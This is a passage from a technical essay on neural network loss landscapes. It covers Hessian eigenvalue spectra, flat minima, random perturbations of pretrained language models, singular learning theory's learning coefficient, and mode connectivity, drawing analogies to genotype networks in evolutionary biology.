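and its eigenvalues are 80 and 0. Moving a distance of 0.01 in the steep direction, which raises both weights, increases the loss by about 0.004. Moving the same distance in the flat direction, which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ three times as much, increases it about a million times less. The increase isn't exactly zero because the perfect solutions lie on a curve, and a straight step leaves the curve slightly. Cooper showed that the same pattern holds more generally. Where the equations are independent, a minimum with zero loss has n positive eigenvalues and d − n eigenvalues equal to zero.

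The Hessian of GPT-2 small would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers estimate the distribution of its eigenvalues (its spectrum) without writing out the matrix. They do this by measuring how the gradient changes when the weights move slightly in chosen directions.

Levent Sagun and colleagues found in 2017 that most eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in small trained networks were close to zero. A few were much larger, and there were roughly as many of these as categories the network had to distinguish. Two years later, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues estimated Hessian spectra for image classifiers with millions of weights and again found most eigenvalues near zero.

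There is less evidence for language models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the full Hessian of a very small GPT trained on Shakespeare. Most eigenvalues were near zero, and the largest was about 217. However, the model's task was a cipher that replaced each letter with its neighbour in the alphabet, which is much easier than predicting text and may need far fewer constrained directions.

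Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They found large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions and the model isn't at a minimum. But they measured the loss on Wikipedia articles, without knowing what text OpenAI had used for training, and they call the result "only indicative". Their calculation also ran for only 10 steps, which summarizes the 120 billion eigenvalues too coarsely to show what share are close to zero.

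Granziol and Juarev's smaller experiments are more informative about how to count free directions. In a language model with 0.6 billion weights, they compared the full Hessian with a version that ignored interactions between layers, which had an average error of 94%. Adding up the free directions within each layer would therefore be unreliable, because a change that leaves the loss the same while the other layers stay fixed may alter it once they move too. Geneticists face the same difficulty with conditionally neutral mutations.

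### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that networks should do better on new data if they sit at a flat minimum, a low-loss point around which the loss rises slowly in many directions. Rounding the weights of such a network does little harm, so the network takes less information to describe, and simpler descriptions of the data tend to generalise better.

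Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they trained the same image classifiers with small and very large batches of data. Both methods fitted the training data well, but the large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new images. This suggested that sharpness might explain how well a network generalises.

Later that year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. For example, every row of this table describes a version of the two-weight chain that triples its input.

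| w₁ | w₂ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1.73 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 290 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 7,200 | 0 |

These networks give the same outputs on all new data, so their differences in sharpness can't affect how well they generalise. Rescaling a ReLU network can also change its sharpness without changing its outputs. Dinh and colleagues concluded that common measures of flatness are of little use for predicting generalisation unless they account for such changes.

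The objection is weaker against counts of free directions. Rescaling the weights can change the size of a nonzero eigenvalue arbitrarily, but at a minimum of the loss it can't make a zero eigenvalue nonzero. In the table, the smaller eigenvalue is zero in every row. In practice, though, researchers report eigenvalues close to zero rather than exactly zero, and rescaling can change how many fall below a given threshold.

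Later tests of flatness have given mixed results. Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 possible predictors of generalisation. Some measures of sharpness did well. Pierre Foret and colleagues then developed sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards weights whose neighbours also have low loss. It often improved accuracy on new data.

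Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical after testing larger models, including some adapted from pretrained ones, with measures of sharpness that don't change when the weights are rescaled. They found that sharpness was a poor guide to generalisation and tended to reflect training settings such as the step size. In several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike the training set. Flatness may help in particular settings, but it isn't a reliable sign that a network has learned the right thing.

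### Random changes to pretrained models

A more direct way to look for free directions is to change all the weights at random and see what happens. Researchers usually add an independent random number to each weight, with a typical size of σ. Near a minimum, the average rise in the loss is about

½ × σ² × (the sum of all the eigenvalues).

Moving the weights along one direction with a tiny eigenvalue may have no noticeable effect on the loss, but moving them along many such directions at once can. Suppose a model has a billion directions with an eigenvalue of 0.001 each. Moving 0.001 along one of them would raise the loss by 0.0000000005. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 along all of them would raise it by 0.5, enough to cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%.

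Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models with 7 to 8 billion weights in random directions and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. The stable region was larger in bigger models. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. That is a substantial change, about half the typical size of GPT-2's weights at the start of its training.

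But the wording of the models' answers often changed even when the final answer remained correct. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on the probabilities of answers instead of marking them right or wrong, performance changed smoothly with distance. The training loss of a language model also depends on probabilities, so moving the weights in a direction that leaves a test score unchanged can still change the loss.

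Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction of the same length as the random ones. Even a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. A random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular harmful one, so random tests can show that most directions are fairly safe and still miss a few that are very harmful.

Randomly perturbing the weights can even improve a model's results. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 random changes with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured how often the changed model matched or beat the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that did so rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from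 8% to 60%.

If a change turned a few right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, roughly half of the changed models would match or beat the original by chance, which makes these shares less remarkable. The results are still striking evidence of tolerance, since every weight in the model had changed. Gan and Isola also found that the share of changes that improved accuracy by at least 5% increased with model size, which is harder to explain by chance.

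They interpret the results as evidence that large pretrained models are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of specialists. Changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others, and more so in larger models. Such effects can cancel out in the training loss because it is an average over many kinds of text. If a change lowers the loss on arithmetic by 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 on an equal amount of chemistry, the average stays the same. A direction can therefore leave the loss unchanged and still alter what the network does, even on its own training data.

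Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. After the network was trained on several types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, including good ones for a straight line. After training on straight lines alone, the network continued them almost perfectly without any changes, and random changes barely affected its predictions. Training on varied curves seems to have caused nearby weights to make different predictions, but the experiment doesn't establish that the same cause operates in language models.

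To exploit the supposed specialists, Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 versions that did best on a small set of problems, and combined their answers by vote. This raised the Countdown accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights from about 65% to 85%. Some gains on other tasks were superficial. On GSM8K, a smaller model gained 19 percentage points from putting correct answers in the required format, which it had previously failed to do, and about 12 from getting more of the mathematics right.

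Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without finding specialists in weight space. They left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random preference for each token to the model's output, then selected the best versions and combined their answers by voting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%. Perturbing a single layer also recovered much of the benefit. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain most of the gains, although they don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

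Their criticism concerns why voting among changed models works so well. It weakens the case that each change uncovers a new skill, but not the finding that single changes often leave a large model's accuracy roughly intact. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests that success depends heavily on the behaviour. Its random search found versions that did better on GSM8K for 12 of 18 models, but found no improved versions of any model for the three behaviours that occupied the narrowest regions of weight space.

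Larger models may tolerate more noise, but longer training can make them less tolerant. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves that in a two-layer linear network, if the noise is large enough, the loss after adding it eventually rises as pretraining continues. The two-weight chain suggests that this happens because the weights grow. An error in w₁ is multiplied by w₂, and an error in w₂ by w₁, so the same noise raises the loss more when the weights are larger.

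### Sloppy parameters

Measured spectra often have no clear gap between constrained and free directions. Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) examined 17 mathematical models from systems biology, which describe processes such as the daily rhythms of cells and have parameters such as the speeds of chemical reactions. In every model, the eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. A few combinations of parameters strongly affected the model's behaviour, while others could change enormously with little effect. Physicists call such models "sloppy".

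Rubing Yang, Jialin Mao and Pratik Chaudhari (2022) found similar spectra in neural networks and traced them to the training data. Images vary a great deal in a few respects, such as overall brightness, and very little in many others. Weights on inputs that vary little have less effect on the loss. In the two-input network, if the second input is 0.001 or −0.001 in every example instead of 0, and the first is 1 or −1, the data constrain both weights, but the curvature for w₂ is a million times smaller than for w₁. Moving w₂ by 1 from its best value raises the loss by only 0.000001, compared with 1 for w₁.

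In a sloppy network, the number of free directions depends on the tolerance. Suppose the eigenvalues are spread evenly on a log scale over ten orders of magnitude, and a direction counts as free if moving a fixed distance along it raises the loss by less than the tolerance. If the resulting eigenvalue cutoff falls within this range, making the tolerance ten times stricter would turn another tenth of all directions from free to constrained. Singular learning theory addresses this with the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter.

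## How does singular learning theory measure what the data constrain?

The number of free directions depends on the tolerance. Singular learning theory measures volume instead of counting directions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades.

In this theory, "loss" means the average loss over all the data that the source of the training set could produce. A direction is therefore not free if it leaves the outputs unchanged on 50,000 training images but changes them on other images from the same source.

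### What makes a model singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions, and if moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A straight line with an adjustable slope and height is regular, since no two settings give the same line. Many standard results in statistics depend on regularity, including the result that, with enough data, the plausible parameters form a bell-shaped cluster around the best ones.

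*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling every other model singular. The two-weight chain is singular because weights of 1 and 3 give the same function as 6 and ½. The name comes from a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters. At some parameter settings of a singular model, this matrix has no inverse, and mathematicians call such a matrix singular.

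The word "singular" also has a geometric meaning. Suppose the chain has to output 0 when its input is 1, so that its loss is (w₁w₂)². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions with zero loss form two straight lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of solutions is not a smooth curve or surface. Larger networks have similar crossings, because a hidden unit can contribute nothing when either its incoming or its outgoing weights are zero.

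### Volume and the learning coefficient

Watanabe showed that, for a small tolerance ε, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about

V(ε) = c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the volume by 100^λ. In a regular model with d weights, each weight must stay within a distance proportional to √ε of its best value, so λ is d/2. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly and the data constrain the weights less.

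The table gives three examples with two weights, x and y, that can each take any value from −1 to 1.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| x² | ½ | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| x²y² | ½ | 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

For x² + y², the low-loss weights form a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.000314 out of the square's total of 4. For x², they form a strip in which x lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and y can have any value. For x²y², the product xy must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which gives a cross-shaped region along both axes. This region covers 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 5.6%, of the square, and the logarithm comes from the multiplicity.

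Counting flat directions can overstate how freely the weights can vary. With the loss x²y², either weight can move alone from the origin without raising the loss, but moving both by 0.5 raises it to 0.0625. The data therefore constrain at least one of the weights to stay near zero, and λ is ½, the same as when the data constrain x alone. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin, so counting flat directions there would treat both weights as free. If both were free, every point near the origin would have the minimum loss and λ would be 0.

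A Hessian also can't distinguish a direction in which the loss never rises from one in which it rises as the fourth power of distance, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. For the loss x⁴, λ is ¼ and 10% of the square has a loss below 0.0001.

When the loss is a product of powers of the weights, each weight has a fraction, which is 1 divided by its exponent. λ is the smallest of these fractions, and m is the number of weights that share it. For x²y² both fractions are ½, so λ is ½ and m is 2. For x²y⁴ they are ½ and ¼, so λ is ¼. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. Replacing y with x × t turns x² + y² into x² × (1 + t²), but it also multiplies areas by the size of x, which changes the fraction for x from ½ to (1 + 1)/2, so λ is 1, as in the table. Watanabe relied on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964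 theorem, which guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for a very broad class of losses.

The learning coefficient also avoids Dinh's objection to measures of flatness. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates does not change λ. Rescaling the weights stretches volumes by a limited factor, which changes c but not the exponent λ.

In a regular model λ is d/2 for any data, but in a singular model it depends on the function being learned. The network that multiplies its input by two 100 × 100 matrices has 20,000 weights. When the correct output depends on all 100 inputs independently, a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives a λ of 5,000, half the number of directions that symmetry does not leave free (10,000). When the correct output is always zero, the formula gives 3,750.

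### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

The learning coefficient matters most in Bayesian learning, where the learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any data, and multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them. Settings that predict the data badly quickly become very improbable as n grows.

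To compare two regions of weight space, one adds up the probability in each. The negative logarithm of this total, up to a constant, is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region, and the region with the lower free energy is more probable. The second term follows from the volume formula. Weights whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n contribute little, so the term depends on the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. That volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

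A learner may therefore end up with a slightly worse solution if more settings of the weights come close to it. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and an accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. Without the smaller terms of the formula, their free energies are as follows.

| Examples | Crude solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 707 |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,276 |
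| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,345 |

The crude solution is more probable until n reaches about 19,800. In this calculation, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the crude solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 examples. Watanabe's theory predicts that Bayesian learning proceeds through a series of such abrupt jumps, called phase transitions, usually towards solutions with a lower loss and a higher λ.

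### Population size and the amount of data

Evolution involves a similar trade-off. In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) drew a precise analogy between certain models of evolution and thermodynamics, and used it to derive how often a population carries each genotype in the long run. In these models, mutations spread through the whole population one at a time, which is realistic only if new mutations are rare enough for each to spread or disappear before the next arrives.

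In the simplest case, a population switches between two variants, one of which has an advantage of s, and mutations in both directions are equally common. By Kimura's formula, a mutation to the better variant is e^((4N − 2)s) times as likely to fix as a mutation back, so the population spends that many times as long with the better variant as with the other. If s is 0.0001, this ratio is 1.5 for a population of 1,000 and 55 for a population of 10,000.

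The number of genotypes that produce each phenotype also matters. If 100 genotypes produce the slightly worse phenotype and only one produces the better phenotype, a population of 10,000 will spend nearly twice as long with the worse phenotype. A population of 20,000 will spend about 3,000 times as long with the better genotype as with any one of the worse genotypes, and so about 30 times as long with the better phenotype. The number of genotypes has the same effect here as the volume of low-loss weights, and population size has the same effect as the number of examples.

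This balance also explains why Ohta's slightly harmful substitutions need not make a species decline indefinitely. As harmful changes accumulate, more mutations can reverse or compensate for them, until beneficial and harmful substitutions are equally common.

Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, compare population size, N, to inverse temperature, which in physics determines how strongly a system favours low-energy states. In Bayesian learning, the size of the data set, n, plays the same role. Just as differences in fitness much smaller than 1/N have little effect on a population, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n have little effect on a Bayesian learner. The size of the data set therefore determines which differences in loss are negligible, so researchers don't have to choose a tolerance.

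The parallel fails for ordinary training because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over every setting that fits, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point. The randomness in SGD depends largely on the step size and batch size, and n doesn't control it the way population size controls drift. In the two-input network whose second input is always 0, a Bayesian learner stays as uncertain about w₂ as it was at the start, but plain gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value.

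In the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who studies the theory, said that no rigorous argument yet extends its predictions from Bayesian learning to SGD. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, lists the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as its author's biggest source of doubt.

Some experimental evidence suggests a connection between Bayesian learning and SGD. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied small networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Under both kinds of learning, the networks switched suddenly between ways of encoding the input, and the loss fell as the estimated λ rose.

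### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. Measuring the volume directly is impractical because random settings of a billion weights would almost never have a low loss. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the volume around one solution.

Their method sends the weights on a random walk from their trained values. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss for a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards the starting point. The estimate is

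nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss.

To see why this works, suppose a network has ten weights and its loss is the sum of the squares of eight of them. Random movement in each constrained direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), while movement in the two free directions doesn't raise it. The total rise is 8/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 4, half the number of constrained directions. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds ¼ to the estimate, which again matches the volume formula.

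Lau and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Aoyagi's formula gives the true value for these networks, and the estimates were accurate on networks of up to 100 million weights. They also rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But they adjusted the random walk by hand to compensate for each rescaling, which they could not do for a network whose scaling they didn't know.

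The word "local" doesn't specify how large a neighbourhood to consider. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it, because the most degenerate point inside it determines λ. For the loss x²y⁴, λ is ½ in a small circle around the point (0, 0.5). Once the circle is large enough to include points where y is 0, λ drops to ¼.

For networks trained on real data, the estimates are far below half the number of weights. Lau and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 1.86 million weights many times and obtained estimates of about 1,000. If these estimates are right, the data constrain the network about as much as 2,000 ordinary constrained directions would, which is about 0.1% of the number of weights. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 3.36 million weights on about 5 billion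 tokens. The estimates from ten training runs were similar and again a tiny fraction of the number of weights.

Solutions with the same training loss can have different values of λ. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated λ was lower and accuracy on new images was higher, even though the training loss fell to about zero in most runs.

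### Changes during training

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while they trained a transformer with about 3 million weights to predict text. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internals during each stage.

In most of the stages, the model learned something recognisable. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer sequences. Some of its attention heads then began to attend to the previous token, and others became induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The loss curve alone shows little sign of these stages.

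A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. It also developed in stages, but Hoogland and colleagues found that statistics from its Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between them.

Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries first and then examined many possible changes, so some matches could be coincidences. They found similar boundaries when they repeated the training from different random starts, which makes coincidence less likely to explain the whole pattern. They call their results preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development.

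*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended the measurements to models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models that all trained on the same text in the same order. They also proved a result about compressing a data set by first describing a model and then using its predictions to encode the data. If some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, and certain other conditions hold, the best description of the model needs about λ more bits each time the amount of data doubles. When λ is lower, a coarser description of the weights is good enough.

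Urdshals and colleagues tested this idea on trained models by rounding the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss rose by 0.5. As training continued, both the estimated λ and the number of values the model needed increased. A straight line relating the two accounted for at least 98% of the variation, although they left some stages of training out of the fit.

This fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Both quantities tend to grow steadily during training, so they would correlate even if they were largely unrelated. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, but Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that. Over a narrow range, both relationships can look straight.

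Other forms of damage gave mixed results. Replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones mostly produced the expected pattern, except late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also mostly produced the expected pattern, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimates for the Pythia models are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the data constrain a language model with 6.9 billion weights less than they constrain the digit classifier. Under the compression formula, a λ of 500 would also mean that the language model's weights could be stored in less than a ten-millionth of a bit each.

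The settings may explain much of this. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so the estimate is 30 times the rise in the loss. A model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8. The estimate therefore can't exceed about 325, however many weights the model has, unless the random walk makes the model worse than uniform guessing.

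Another problem is that a walk can underestimate λ if it is too short, as Lau and colleagues warn. For linear networks with 100 million weights, they took 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. Urdshals and colleagues took only 100 steps in each of four walks, for models with a billion weights or more. They also could not get stable estimates with the theoretically recommended value of β. Some of the conditions that would guarantee an accurate random walk don't hold for all neural networks.

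Researchers usually reply that they can still compare estimates made with the same settings. Urdshals and colleagues compare a model only with earlier versions of itself, and Lau and colleagues change one feature of training at a time. Such comparisons support claims that one network is more degenerate than another, provided that any error affects both estimates similarly. They don't show what share of a language model's weights the data constrain.

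Murfet told Filan that it is also uncertain whether phase transitions matter in very large models. The theory describes learning from independent examples, which fits the first phase of a language model's training if each long passage counts as one example. Urdshals and colleagues say the theory does not yet explain the abilities that models gain from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

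Another objection is that weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, can make the loss rise in every direction. Adding a penalty of 0.001 × (x² + y²) to the loss x² does this and raises λ from ½ to 1. But λ describes the limit as the tolerance approaches zero. At a tolerance of 0.01, the penalty only reduces the low-loss share of the square from 10% to about 9.8%. A Bayesian would also treat the penalty as part of the prior, whose influence does not grow with the amount of data.

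The weight decay penalty isn't a constraint from the data, and Lau and colleagues leave it out of the loss when they estimate λ. In their experiments with ResNet18, stronger penalties led to lower estimates. Weight decay seems to have moved the network towards more degenerate solutions, even though it removed free directions from the full training objective.

Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, objected that a preference for a low λ can't by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example of a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1. The model computes a simple function when w is 1 and looks up its answers in a random table when w is 0. In between, it mixes the two in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The simple function has a λ of ½ and the random table has a λ of 1/16. If the mean squared difference between the two functions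 is 1, about 56% of the possible weights come within 0.0001 of the random table by the same measure, compared with 0.13% for the simple function. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are less arbitrary, since their weights define a computation instead of blending two existing ones, but they haven't proved it.

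## Are equally good solutions connected to one another?

The local learning coefficient describes the region around one solution. Training the same network from a different random start gives different weights with a similar loss, and the coefficient doesn't show whether a low-loss path connects the two solutions.

Biologists have long asked a similar question about genotypes. In 1970 John Maynard Smith compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time. Every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. He argued that working proteins must likewise form networks linked by single changes, because natural selection can't carry a population through a series of useless intermediates.

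### Genotype networks

A genotype's mutational robustness is the share of its possible single mutations that leave its phenotype unchanged. An RNA strand of 100 letters has 300 single mutants, since each letter can change to any of three others. If 90 of them have the original phenotype, the strand's robustness is 30%. Genotypes that share a phenotype and are linked by single mutations form a genotype network, which biologists also call a neutral network.

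RNA is the standard example because computers can predict part of its phenotype from its sequence. A strand folds back on itself where its letters pair: G with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The list of paired positions is its secondary structure.

In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (1994), Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues took random walks away from starting strands of 100 letters, keeping only the changes that preserved the predicted structure. Each step changed either one unpaired letter or both letters of a pair. About a fifth of the walks ended at sequences that differed from the original in every position.

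Christian Reidys, Peter Stadler and Schuster (1997) then worked out when such a network should be connected. In their model, each sequence has the required structure with the same probability p, independently of the others, so p is also the average robustness. Full connection fails if any sequence is isolated, with no neighbour that shares its structure. There are 4ⁿ sequences of n letters, and each has 3n neighbours, so the expected number of isolated sequences is

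p × 4ⁿ × (1 − p)³ⁿ = p × [4(1 − p)³]ⁿ.

This number grows with sequence length if the bracket is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1. The bracket equals 1 when p is 1 − 4^(−1/3), or about 37%. Reidys and colleagues showed that long sequences almost certainly form one connected network above this threshold. For 100 letters, the formula gives about 16 trillion isolated sequences when p is 30%, but only 0.0000002 when p is 40%.

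Full connection is a very strict standard, though. When p is 30%, fewer than one in 10⁴⁶ of the sequences with the structure are isolated. One very large network can form at a far lower p, roughly when each sequence has on average more than one neighbour with the same structure. With 300 neighbours per sequence, that threshold is about 0.3%, and it is even lower for longer sequences because they have more neighbours.

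Real RNA differs from the random model. Single mutations can change a G–C pair to G–U and then to A–U without breaking it, but no series of single mutations can change G–C to C–G without breaking the pair. In 2012 Steffen Schaper, Iain Johnston and Ard Louis found that the sequences for a structure with n pairs typically split into at least 2ⁿ separate networks, which is more than 1,000 for ten pairs. Schuster and colleagues' walks could move between these networks because they changed both letters of a pair at once. Whether genotypes are connected therefore depends on which changes count as a single step.

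### Robustness and new phenotypes

A more robust genotype has fewer neighbours with different phenotypes, so robustness might seem to prevent innovation. If a genotype has 300 neighbours, 60 of them have different phenotypes when its robustness is 80%, compared with 240 when its robustness is 20%.

In *Robustness and Evolvability: A Paradox Resolved* (2008), Andreas Wagner argued that robustness limits a single genotype's access to new phenotypes but can increase access for a phenotype as a whole. A robust phenotype tends to have a large genotype network. A population can spread across this network while keeping the phenotype, and different parts of the network are close to different new phenotypes. In predicted RNA structures, Wagner found that more robust sequences had fewer new structures within one mutation, but more robust structures had more new structures around their entire networks.

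Earlier work on simulated gene regulation had suggested the same. According to Whitacre and Bender (2009) in *Degeneracy*, Ciliberti and colleagues found networks that connected genotypes almost as different from each other as random ones and that bordered a very large number of other phenotypes.

Whitacre and Bender's simulations suggest that the source of robustness also affects access to new phenotypes. They modelled proteins that could each perform up to two functions, and when a mutation disabled one protein, others could switch functions to compensate. They compared a version in which the proteins came in sets of exact duplicates with one in which each protein shared only some of its functions with any other. Systems with partial overlap tended to have access to orders of magnitude more new phenotypes, and neither the size nor the shape of the genotype networks explained the difference.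 In a neural network, weight symmetries resemble the exact duplicates, and other free directions resemble the partial overlap.

Few experiments have mapped every genotype in a region. In *A Rugged yet Easily Navigable Fitness Landscape* (2023), Andrei Papkou and colleagues did so for nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters allow 4⁹ = 262,144 versions of the gene, and the team measured how well bacteria with more than 260,000 of them grew in the presence of the drug. They found 514 peaks, or genotypes that no single mutation could improve. Even so, many routes led to the highest peaks through steps that each increased fitness, and chance strongly influenced which peak a population would reach.

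These routes show that a landscape with hundreds of separate peaks need not trap a population at a poor one. But they go uphill, so they are not evidence for a genotype network, in which fitness stays level. Nine letters is also a very short sequence. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, collected 155 complete landscapes of DNA, RNA and proteins, but these average only about 14,000 variants each. Claims about networks that cross the whole space of long sequences still rest mostly on computer models.

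### Curved paths through weight space

The weights of a neural network can change continuously, so a path between two networks can be divided into arbitrarily small steps. Two solutions are mode connected if the loss stays low along some path between them. This is usually measured by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss at its two ends.

The shape of the path matters even in the two-weight chain. Weights of 1 and 3 triple the input, as do weights of 3 and 1. Halfway along the straight line between these solutions, both weights are 2, so an input of 2 gives an output of 8 instead of 6 and the loss is 4. The curve of pairs whose product is 3 connects the two solutions with zero loss. A path with a single bend, where both weights are about 1.69, keeps the loss to at most about 0.1.

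Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues looked for such bends in large image classifiers in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). They trained two networks from different random starts and fixed them as the ends of a path. The bend was a third complete set of weights that started halfway between the two. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss of the network at that point, and used the gradient to move the bend.

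For a 164-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, this removed almost the whole barrier.

| | Highest training loss | Highest error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| The two trained networks | 0.08 | 24.4% |
| Straight line between them | 5.53 | 98.8% |
| Smooth curve with one adjustable point | 0.10 | 26.1% |

Guessing at random would give an error of 99%, so the worst network on the straight line had lost almost everything the networks at the two ends had learned. The method also worked on a small network that predicted the next word in a text, though less well. There can be many such paths. When Garipov and colleagues connected the same two networks twice, the bends in the two paths were about 30 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks.

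Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it couldn't slide towards one end. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. Finding one path took about as much computation as training the network.

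High accuracy along a path is much weaker evidence that two solutions are connected than low loss is. Garipov and colleagues point out that in some ReLU networks, shrinking all the weights in the right proportions leaves every classification unchanged until the weights reach zero. Any two such networks can therefore be joined by shrinking the weights of one to zero and then growing those of the other, with good accuracy everywhere except at zero. The training loss rises a great deal along this path because it also depends on the confidence of the network's predictions.

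### Why extra units help

Adding hidden units can remove a barrier. In the two-weight chain, weights of −1 and −3 triple the input just as 1 and 3 do, but any path between the two pairs passes through a point where a weight is zero, which makes the output 0 and the loss 36. If the network has a second hidden unit whose weights both start at zero, that unit's contribution to the output can grow as the first unit's shrinks, keeping the total at three times the input. Once the first unit contributes nothing, its weights can change sign, and its contribution can then grow again as the second unit's shrinks. The loss stays at zero throughout.

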